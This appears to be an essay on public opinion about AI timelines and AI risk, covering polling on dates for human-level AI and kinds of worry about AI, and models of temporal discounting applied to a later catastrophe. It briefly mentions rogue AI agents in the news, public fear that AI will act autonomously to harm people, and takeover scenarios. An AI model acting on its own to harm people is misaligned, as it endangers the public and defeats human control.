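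None of these surveys asked for the date of human-level AI in the same words before and after 2022. The closest comparison is between surveys that differ in wording and method, which gave a typical date of about 2028 in 2018 and of five years away in 2023, which is also 2028. This comparison could easily miss a shift of several years in either direction. But the public's date was already so early that it had little room to move closer.

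### Surprised by the pace, with the same dates

About half of Americans say AI is moving faster than they expected. Public First found that 51% said so in 2024, up by about a fifth from the year before, which implies roughly 43% in 2023. A slight majority gave the same answer in a Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026. In the UK, 38% told Public First in 2023 that recent progress had been faster than expected, and 8% said it had been slower.

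Public First asked Americans in both years whether the pace of AI had surprised them and when they expected human-level AI. The share who were surprised by how fast AI was advancing rose by about 8 points, but the share who expected human-level AI by 2039 went from 56% to 55%, so growing surprise is not proof that expected dates have moved.

One explanation is that most people had no date in mind to revise. "Faster than I expected" may mean that AI suddenly seems to be everywhere. Another is that people are surprised by things they have come across, such as chatbots and fake videos, which they may not connect with a machine as smart as a human. And the 28% who think such a machine already exists have no date to bring forward.

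The surprise has also persisted. People who fully adjusted their expectations after each surprise would be as likely to find the next year's progress slower than expected as faster. If about half the public was still surprised in the same direction in 2026 as in 2024, many people probably hadn't adjusted enough. The two polls had different respondents, so this is only suggestive, but it fits with expected dates staying the same while AI improves.

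### Earlier than the experts, and later

For years, surveys showed the public expecting human-level AI much sooner than experts did. In a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, respondents' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2026. The Centre compared this with a 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose forecast reached 50% in 2061. Walsh's experts also said 2061, 22 years later than his newspaper readers. An older expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the 50% point between 2040 and 2050.

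The researchers' forecasts later moved closer to the public's. Grace and colleagues found that nearly all of the shift came between 2022 and 2023, bringing the combined forecast to 2047.

LEAP has the most recent expert dates, which use a demanding standard for AGI set by the Forecasting Research Institute. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, while superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

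The expert answers therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50). For the overall chance to be 50%, the chance assuming AGI arrives at all must be 62.5%. The experts' median forecasts under that assumption are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts 62.5% at around 2057. That is the closest equivalent to the 2026 and 2061 dates above, but it is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public.

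Definitions probably account for much of the old gap between the public and the experts. In 2016 researchers were asked about machines better than all humans at all tasks, while in 2018 the public was asked about machines better than the median human at almost all tasks. The Centre for the Governance of AI rejected this explanation, partly because the gap seemed too large for wording to explain. It also argued that its 2017 pilot had used the experts' definition and still produced early dates. But the pilot described programs that do tasks "as successfully as the average human can", which is a much easier standard than the researchers'. Grace and colleagues also later found a 69-year difference between researchers' dates for "tasks" and for "occupations", about twice the gap between the public and the experts.

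The format of the question is a less likely cause, because the 2018 survey gave people fixed years, and AI researchers tend to give later dates in that format. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain much either, since respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave dates close to everyone else's.

When pollsters describe specific tasks, the public gives later dates than the experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. In the Swedish survey, which specified "all types of jobs", most of the public said never.

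The same contrast appears within a single American sample. In April 2026, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 activities, now and a decade from now. Each person rated a random 15 of them. A majority expected AI to at least match professionals by 2036 in only five activities: translating languages, creating software, predicting the weather, predicting the stock market and recommending content. The share was 42% for driving cars and 34% for surgery.

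More surprisingly, people expected hardly any progress. Averaged across the 22 activities, the share who expected AI to match or beat professionals in ten years was only 4 percentage points higher than the share who said it already did. For translation, the ten-year share was 3 points lower. These answers are consistent with a belief that AI will become more intelligent than people well after 2036, but they are much harder to reconcile with an expectation of human-level AI in 2028.

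The likeliest explanation is that "as smart as a human" and "able to do what professionals do" are different ideas to most people. A chatbot that can answer almost any factual question already seems smart. In a July 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI was better than humans at questions that need factual knowledge, while 18% thought it was worse. They were more evenly divided on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and more of them thought AI was worse at creativity (37%) than better (25%). Someone who thinks of intelligence as knowledge can believe that human-level AI is already here and still doubt that AI will ever perform surgery.

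Experts are also more likely to know how quickly the measured abilities have been growing. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, a doubling in about eight months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks around the end of 2027, ten years before the public's median date for them. Experts also expected a slowdown, but a much smaller one, forecasting 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. Most people probably answered the two questions separately, without working out what one implied for the other, though they may have had reasons to expect progress almost to stop.

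### How the forecasts have fared

By December 2026, the public's forecasts look too early for AGI and too late for specific abilities.

The AIMS median of two years implied that AGI would arrive in mid-2025. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, it had still not arrived that October, when GPT-5 scored just over half the available marks. In 2023, 28% of Americans surveyed by Public First said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. They were further from correct by the same standard, because GPT-4, that year's leading model, scored far lower than GPT-5.

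The 2018 forecast is harder to judge. The definition respondents saw covers almost all economically relevant tasks, including physical ones, and no AI system does nearly all of those as of December 2026. That doesn't make a forecast of a 50% chance by 2026 wrong, and it would take many such forecasts to show whether the public's probabilities are too high. The median respondent's 54% was for 2028, which is still to come. The public's answer also looks less naive than it once did, because AI researchers, who gave 2061 in 2016, have since moved 14 years towards it.

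The public's forecasts for specific AI abilities proved too low almost immediately. On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. That was already past the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and close to the experts' 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5. As of December, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is not the same as 80% success on METR's tasks, but 2037 now looks far too late, and the experts' 2030 probably does too.

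Software tasks are only one measure, so the public's error about them doesn't show that its dates for human-level AI are too late. But it is evidence against the idea that those early dates come from a considered view of how fast AI is improving, because people with such a view would be unlikely to have put eight-hour tasks as far off as 2037. This is a problem for the first premise, which assumes that people have a timeline that can move. Many seem to feel that smart machines are close and, separately, to expect those machines to be able to do little.

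## What "worried about AI" means in a survey

Worry about AI, like the date people expect human-level AI to arrive, is hard to measure. Pollsters use words like "worried" and "concerned" for how people feel, how likely they think a disaster is, and what they want the government to do about it. The same person can give an alarmed answer to one of these questions and a calm answer to another, so any claim that nearer dates bring more worry needs to specify the kind of worry.

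### Five kinds of concern

The table lists five things that polls report as concern, each with a question from an actual survey. The severity question comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. The rank question comes from Gallup (2026), an American polling company that asks it nearly every month.

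| Kind of concern | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of worry | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Judged likelihood | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Politico, reported by Anadolu Agency) | 63% say at least moderate |
| Judged severity | "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" (Hoes and Gilardi) | Catastrophes and present harms rated about equal |
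| Rank among problems | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup) | 31% named an economic problem in September 2026 |
| Demand for action | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% in favour |

People can want action without feeling worried. The two Quinnipiac results in the table imply that at least 13% of Americans support safety standards without being concerned about human survival.

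People can also expect a harm without worrying about it, especially if they think it will fall on someone else. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

Others worry but feel powerless. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, says that his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own, and that he can't do anything to control it.

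A harm that would be terrible can still seem unlikely, like an asteroid strike. Hoes and Gilardi's question separates severity from likelihood with the words "if it were to occur", but many pollsters combine the two. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. "Serious" could mean likely, severe or both.

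A nearer date could change only some of these answers. Suppose Dana used to expect human-level AI in 2045 and now expects it in 2030. If she thinks it might cause a catastrophe, she should now see a higher chance of one within the next ten years, even if she thinks one is no more likely to happen eventually. She has no reason to think the catastrophe would be any worse. Whether she feels more afraid, ranks AI above the cost of living or wants new laws depends on her psychology and her politics.

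### The level of worry in September 2026

In Quinnipiac's poll from the second half of September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The question asked about a threat that "could potentially" arise, so even a person who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be somewhat concerned.

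Public First ran the Politico poll online from 13 to 15 September with 2,064 adults. It measured how likely respondents thought it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

Wording matters as much in questions about worry as in questions about dates. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, reported by Android Central, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". About eight months later, 27% of registered voters in the poll Jain describes called human extinction from AI likely. News from those months is unlikely to have halved the figure. "Extinct" is a stricter word than "destroy", and people may say "somewhat likely" when they mean something could well happen. A "moderate risk" can mean a lower chance still, which may be why the Politico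 poll gave the highest total of the three.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict the Quinnipiac poll, in which human misuse of AI concerned more people than autonomous agents did. Quinnipiac made people choose between the two, so someone very worried about both could pick only one.

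The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked a random sample of 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Answers about pace are the least direct evidence about fear of catastrophe, because people may want AI to slow down for the sake of jobs, schools or the environment. Respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

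The gap between the political parties also varies with the kind of concern. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on the seriousness of AI's risks and 22 points apart on its pace (76% and 54% said "too fast"). In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties think it is important to keep AI under human control.

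All these results come from September, an unusual month. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for AI development to slow down, and rogue AI agents were in the news. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who expected more harm was 53%, hardly changed. General opinion of AI therefore seems not to have changed much in September, but fear for human survival could have risen without affecting opinion about daily life.

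### Do leading questions create the alarm?

Some critics think pollsters produce much of this worry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes this argument against a survey by Blue Rose Research in *Polling as Propaganda*. The survey report ends by identifying the messages about AI that most increase support for Democrats.

ITIF has three main complaints about the survey:

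- It offered false choices. One question set help for American workers against incentives that let tech companies profit while eliminating jobs, which leaves out the possibility that new technology raises living standards for everyone.
- It used loaded language. Respondents read about an economy "already rigged for the elite", and Blue Rose then presented the 64% who agreed as a finding.
- It put the alarming numbers first. The report gave prominence to the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and much less to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future.

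The complaint about wording is fair. In a question about prices, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked people to choose between saying that big corporations are raising prices unfairly and the government should step in, and saying that corporations should be able to charge whatever the market allows. Someone who disliked both corporations and price controls could only answer "not sure", which 22% of respondents chose.

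The complaint about the headline number is weaker, because a person can be optimistic about AI in general and still think that a machine far smarter than any human would do harm. The 69% and the 44% come from different questions, and anyone studying fear of catastrophe needs the one about superintelligence.

Majorities express concern even when the questions are balanced. AP-NORC's respondents could say that AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed, and most still said too fast. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback when it asked about safety standards, which should have reduced support, yet only 9% were opposed. ITIF itself accepts that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

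The criticism still partly applies to neutral polls, because any question about human survival brings up a danger the respondent may not have thought about for months. Balanced answer options can't correct for that. The best check is to ask people what is on their minds without mentioning AI.

### Few people name AI first

AI ranks low when pollsters ask people which issues matter most. Blue Rose's January 2026 survey ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more in importance than any other issue over the previous year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, cites an April Fox News poll in which Americans named their most important issue in their own words. Fox had no category for AI and put only 1% of the answers under "other", so Free Systems concludes that no more than 1% named AI. The true share could be a little higher, because Fox might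 have counted an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" under the economy.

September's alarm doesn't seem to have changed this much. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities for the midterm elections in late October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. It also mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so people can have strong views about a local effect of AI without ranking AI highly as an issue.

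In Jain's poll, believing that AI was likely to cause human extinction had little to do with considering AI a top issue. Of all voters, 27% called extinction likely, and 25% did so but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% did both. Since 6% of voters put AI in their top two, roughly two-thirds of those who did so didn't call extinction likely. AI was a top-two issue for about 7% of voters who called extinction likely and for 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because the figures are rounded, the true difference could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

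The poll doesn't establish the claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care". Voters could pick only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent has good reason to make the cost of living one of them. They may also have considered what an election can change. Gallup's question is further limited to the most important problem facing the country "today", so someone could be terrified of a catastrophe they expect in 2040 and still correctly leave it out.

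Low salience is therefore poor evidence that people care less about later harms, though it is better evidence of how often they think about AI. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose bans on automation in most industries but support them in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is greatest. If they are right, AI will rise up the rankings after a visible crisis, regardless of when people expect human-level AI.

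### Present harms against catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from harms that AI already causes. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology but not by other traits.

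The researchers randomly assigned participants in each study to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

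The first study measured what the researchers called capability by asking "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They later realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact. In the second study, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

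The table gives the effects of reading the headlines about catastrophe. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by luck alone, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
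|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
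| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third study.

The comparison between present harms and catastrophe bears more directly on timelines. In the third study, people in all four groups rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms and AI as less capable of causing it, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, and Gilardi calls them "much more worried" in the university's press release, which Neuroscience News carries in *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. These ratings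 don't measure worry, though greater worry about present harms is a reasonable inference from them.

People may care less about AI catastrophe than about present harms for reasons other than its later date. Present harms are more certain, since biased decisions and fake videos already exist and are almost bound to continue over the next ten years. They are also more familiar, and a person can more easily imagine being the victim.

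The ten-year limit adds another difficulty. Someone who is sure that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2045 should give it a low rating for the next ten years. The expected date would then affect the answer only by changing how likely a catastrophe is within those ten years, even if the person cared as much about 2045 as about tomorrow.

The question about impact had no time limit, and respondents gave catastrophe and misinformation equal ratings. They may have given catastrophe less weight because it seemed further off, but the equal ratings could also come from the scale. A respondent who gives job losses a 9 can't rate a global catastrophe a hundred times higher when the scale stops at 10. The experiments are good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't make people worry less about other harms, but they don't show whether people worry less about harms that are further in the future.

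### Why warnings of extinction haven't mobilised people

Campaigners have been warning the public about extinction from AI since at least 2023, with little sustained response. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own experience, such as a takeover by superintelligent machines.

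In June 2025 the researchers, who work for advocacy and communications organisations, also polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

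An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth of the six themes.

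This method ranks the themes reliably but gives little information about how persuasive each one is. One theme has to finish last even if all six would persuade people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme, so a single unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or contact a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

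Some of the three explanations are more convincing than others. Stories about teenage suicides drew the strongest response in the search data, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Both results count against the idea that reminders of death put people off. The public's forecasts for software tasks implied that AI progress would slow sharply, which fits the idea that people underestimate exponential growth, but the message test didn't cover that explanation.

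Personal experience fits the evidence best. Trippenbach and colleagues consider an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion on nuclear war even though no such war had happened. They reply that nuclear war was more familiar to viewers than an AI takeover is, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this account, hearing that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 instead of 2045 might do little to mobilise people, because an earlier takeover would be just as hard to picture.

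## Why a later harm might weigh less: discounting, uncertainty and present bias

The argument's second premise is that people give later harms less weight. Economists call this temporal discounting, and they usually study it by asking people to choose between money now and more money later. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 in a year is discounting the later sum. She may want the money sooner, or she may doubt that it will arrive. In their review of this research, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for caring less about a later outcome for any reason, including such doubt, and "time preference" for caring less only because it is later.

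Someone with a pure time preference should care more about an AI catastrophe whenever its expected date moves closer, but someone who discounts later harms because of doubt should care more only if the new date also reduces that doubt.

### Three discount curves

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight a person puts on something t years away. A weight of 1 means it matters as much as it would now, and 0.5 means it matters half as much.

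In the exponential form, the weight falls by the same proportion every year:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + r)^t

where r is the annual discount rate. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced an equivalent formula in 1937, although explaining choices over time was not his main aim. He wanted to measure satisfaction and needed a way to compare it at different dates, as Fiévet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, explains. Samuelson assumed a constant rate "for simplicity", and thought it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people behave as his model requires. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound interest.

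In the hyperbolic form, the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets how steep the curve is. Frederick and colleagues trace this version to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur in the 1980s. George Ainslie had suggested the simpler 1/t in 1975. The discount rate at any point on the curve is k / (1 + kt), so with k = 0.1 it starts at 10% a year, falls to about 5% after nine years and reaches about 2% after 34.

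The quasi-hyperbolic form treats the present as a special case:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for any later t

δ (delta) expresses the exponential rate r in another form, since δ = 1 / (1 + r). β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything in the future, however soon it will happen. This reduction is present bias. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the formula to study why people who want to save tie up their money in homes and pensions. He drew his example curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The weight falls from 1 now to 0.594 next year and 0.588 the year after, so almost all of that drop happens in the first year.

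### Choices that reverse

Economists looked beyond exponential discounting partly because people's choices can reverse as a date approaches. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. In both cases, waiting one more day would earn her an extra $10.

Present bias can explain this. This example uses β = 0.6 and ignores δ because the delays are so short. A month ahead, the $100 is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60 to her and the $110 is worth $66, so she is willing to wait. When the 30th day comes, the $100 counts in full while the $110 is still worth only $66, so she takes the smaller sum. The hyperbolic form can produce the same switch. The exponential form can't, because each extra day of waiting reduces a sum's value by the same proportion.

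Experimenters have found such reversals in people and in pigeons. But the experiments Frederick and colleagues cite show people holding both preferences at the same time. Concluding that the same people would change their minds a month later requires a further assumption.

Present bias may matter more for precautions against a catastrophe than for worry about it. Suppose a precaution takes 70 units of effort and prevents a harm of 100 units several years from now. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, the harm weighs 60. The effort weighs the full 70 if made today, so the precaution doesn't seem worth taking, but only 42 if made next year, so it seems worth taking then. Every year, a person could sincerely favour acting the next year, without becoming less worried about the harm.

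### From 2060 to 2035

Suppose someone in 2026 expects a catastrophe in 2060, then comes to expect the same catastrophe in 2035. The delay shrinks from 34 years to 9. The table shows the weight of the harm under each formula, with other dates for comparison. The last column includes no discounting except present bias.

| Expected year | Exponential, r = 0.03 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | Present bias only, β = 0.6, δ = 1 |
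|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2045 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2035 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2027 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The move from 2060 to 2035 roughly doubles the weight under the exponential and hyperbolic formulas. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula it rises by only 29%, and present bias contributes nothing to the rise, because β appears in both weights and cancels:

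(β × δ^9) / (β × δ^34) = 1 / δ^25 = 1.29

Someone with a much stronger present bias, say β = 0.3, would show exactly the same 29% rise.

So present bias alone doesn't predict that worry grows steadily as dates shorten. In the last column, the harm has the same weight in 2060, 2035 and 2027, and that weight rises by two-thirds when the harm arrives. If the public is short-sighted in the sense of being present-biased, its worry should come only when the catastrophe begins. This conflicts with the claim, which people often make, that a short-sighted public will start to worry as AGI gets closer.

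The other two formulas do predict steady growth, but with different timing. Under the exponential formula, moving the date from 2060 to 2050 raises the weight by 34%, and moving it from 2035 to 2030 raises it by 16%. Under the hyperbolic formula, the five-year move has the larger effect, raising the weight by 36%, compared with 29% for the ten-year move. If people discount hyperbolically, cutting five years from an early date could cause more alarm than cutting ten from a distant one.

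Few people are certain of a single year, and when someone's expectation is spread over a range that includes the present, present bias gives a nearer forecast slightly more weight. Suppose someone with the weights in the last column is sure a catastrophe is coming and thinks every year from 2026 to 2093 equally likely, so her halfway point is about 2060. One of those 68 years counts as now, which makes the average weight 0.606. If she narrows the range to 2026–2043, her halfway point moves to about 2035 and the average weight rises to 0.622, an increase of less than 3%.

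The effect of present bias also depends on how long "now" lasts. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, illustrates the bias with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, so "now" lasts less than an hour. But he took the formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who devised it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. If "now" means a person's own lifetime, β applies to a catastrophe after her death but not to one before it, so it no longer cancels when the two are compared.

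### How steep the curves are

The doubling in the example depends on an illustrative discount rate of 3%. Frederick and colleagues collected estimates ranging from −6% a year to infinity, and the range did not narrow as methods developed. Moving the harm from 2060 to 2035 would raise its weight 33-fold at 15% a year, from 0.009 to 0.28, but would make no difference at 0%, the rate in two of the health studies they list.

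Some of the patterns in these experiments suggest that people would discount a catastrophe, which is a very large loss, at a low rate. People discount large amounts less than small ones. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, $15 now was worth as much to people as $60 in a year, but $3,000 now was worth only as much as $4,000 in a year. People also discount losses less than gains. When Thaler asked how much they would pay to put off a traffic fine, their answers implied much lower rates than their answers about winning money.

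The evidence for the hyperbolic curve is also weakest over the long delays that matter here. Thaler's participants discounted at 345% a year over one month and 19% a year over ten years, as the hyperbolic curve predicts. But when Frederick and colleagues left out studies with average delays of a year or less, rates no longer fell as delays grew. In another experiment, Daniel Read divided two years into three eight-month periods and found about the same rate in each. People also discounted more across the three periods combined than when they judged the two years as a whole. Rates may therefore look high over short delays because the interval is short, rather than because it is close to the present. When people compare a harm in 2035 with one in 2060, the exponential curve may describe their discounting about as well as the hyperbolic one.

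Estimates of discounting based on money also reflect factors unrelated to a catastrophe. Inflation makes later money worth less, and people who expect to be richer in the future have less use for extra money then. One study asked participants who had lived through three-digit inflation to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was "temporarily short of funds". Some of them probably asked for more money in return for waiting because they doubted they would be paid, so impatience alone probably doesn't explain their answers.

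A further problem is that these studies measure choices, while the argument is about worry. In many experiments, a good number of people choose to suffer a loss immediately instead of later. One explanation is dread, since postponing something unpleasant means having longer to think about it. George Loewenstein's model of anticipation includes this feeling. In the model, a harm of size v that is t years away adds

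α × γ^t × v

to a person's distress today, where α (alpha) is how strongly she feels things in advance and γ (gamma), a number below 1, is how much of that feeling survives each extra year of distance. A nearer harm therefore causes more dread now, even in someone who would rather get it over with. This supports the argument better than choices about money do, but it is a model of how dread might work and not a measurement of how fast it fades. Nobody would want to get extinction over with, so choices about traffic fines may be a poor guide in any case.

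### Doubt, rescue and death

People with no pure time preference can still have good reasons to be less concerned about later harms.

One reason a later harm might weigh less is doubt that it will happen. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of one group chose 100 Dutch florins immediately over 110 florins in a month. When another group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins immediately and a 50% chance of 110 florins in a month, only 39% preferred the immediate chance. The delay was the same for both groups, so much of the first group's apparent impatience seems to have been a preference for certainty. An AI catastrophe is uncertain at any date, so the steep discounting in experiments that promise money for certain may not apply to it.

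Researchers can tell participants to treat a later outcome as certain, but Frederick and colleagues question whether people do this, or even can. The same problem would affect a survey that asked people to treat a catastrophe in 2060 as certain.

People may also worry less about a later harm because they trust that someone will fix the problem first. Suppose that Eva cares as much about 2060 as about today, but thinks there is a 3% chance each year that researchers will find a lasting way to keep AI safe. The chance that they still haven't found one after t years is 0.97^t, which is 0.36 for 2060 and 0.76 for 2035. These numbers are almost identical to the weights of someone who discounts at 3% a year, so we couldn't distinguish trust from discounting by asking people how much they worry about each date.

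Eva should still worry more when her expected date moves to 2035, because researchers have 25 fewer years to find a solution. Nearer dates can raise worry even without pure time preference. But Eva might expect the faster progress behind the new date to speed up safety research too. If she now puts the yearly chance of a solution at about 11%, the chance of having none by 2035 is roughly what it used to be for 2060, and she has no reason to worry more. Someone who doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem also has no reason to worry more, because he never thought the extra 25 years would help.

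People may also give a later harm less weight because they expect to be dead by then. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae remarked that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts, and he thought people saved more when they had safe jobs and lived in healthy places. Frederick and colleagues credit him with founding the study of how people weigh the present against the future.

Suppose Gina is 30 in 2026 and Hal is 70. In 2035 they would be 39 and 79, and in 2060 they would be 64 and 104. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table* reproduces national figures for 2021, a pandemic year, when a 70-year-old man could expect to live another 13.7 years on average and a woman another 16. Suppose also, in round numbers, that Gina has a 98% chance of living to 2035 and an 85% chance of living to 2060, and that Hal's chances are 75% and almost zero.

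If Hal and Gina care only about what happens to them, moving the date from 2060 to 2035 takes Hal from having almost nothing to fear to having a good deal to fear. Gina's chance of being alive for the catastrophe rises by only 13 percentage points. If people discounted later harms mainly because they might not live to see them, news of nearer dates should produce the largest proportional rise in worry among older people.

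Gina also has a reason to prefer the later date that doesn't involve discounting. If a catastrophe killed everyone in 2060, she would lose the 18 to 21 years she could still expect at 64, according to the same table. If it happened in 2035, she would also lose most of the 25 years in between, though it would be no worse for the world as a whole. Hal, at 79, would lose about eight years.

Both of them may also care about people who will outlive them. If Hal has a granddaughter Gina's age, he may still care about what happens in 2060, even if he expects to be dead by then. Experiments that ask about lives instead of money can measure how much weight people give to those who will outlive them.

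### Distant events in outline

All of these explanations concern how much weight a person gives the catastrophe, which they treat as the same event at either date. In construal level theory, distance changes what people picture. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, propose that people think of distant events in terms of a few essential features and of near events in terms of concrete details. For example, people are more likely to think of locking a door as "securing the house" if they imagine doing it next year, and as "putting a key in the lock" if they imagine doing it tomorrow.

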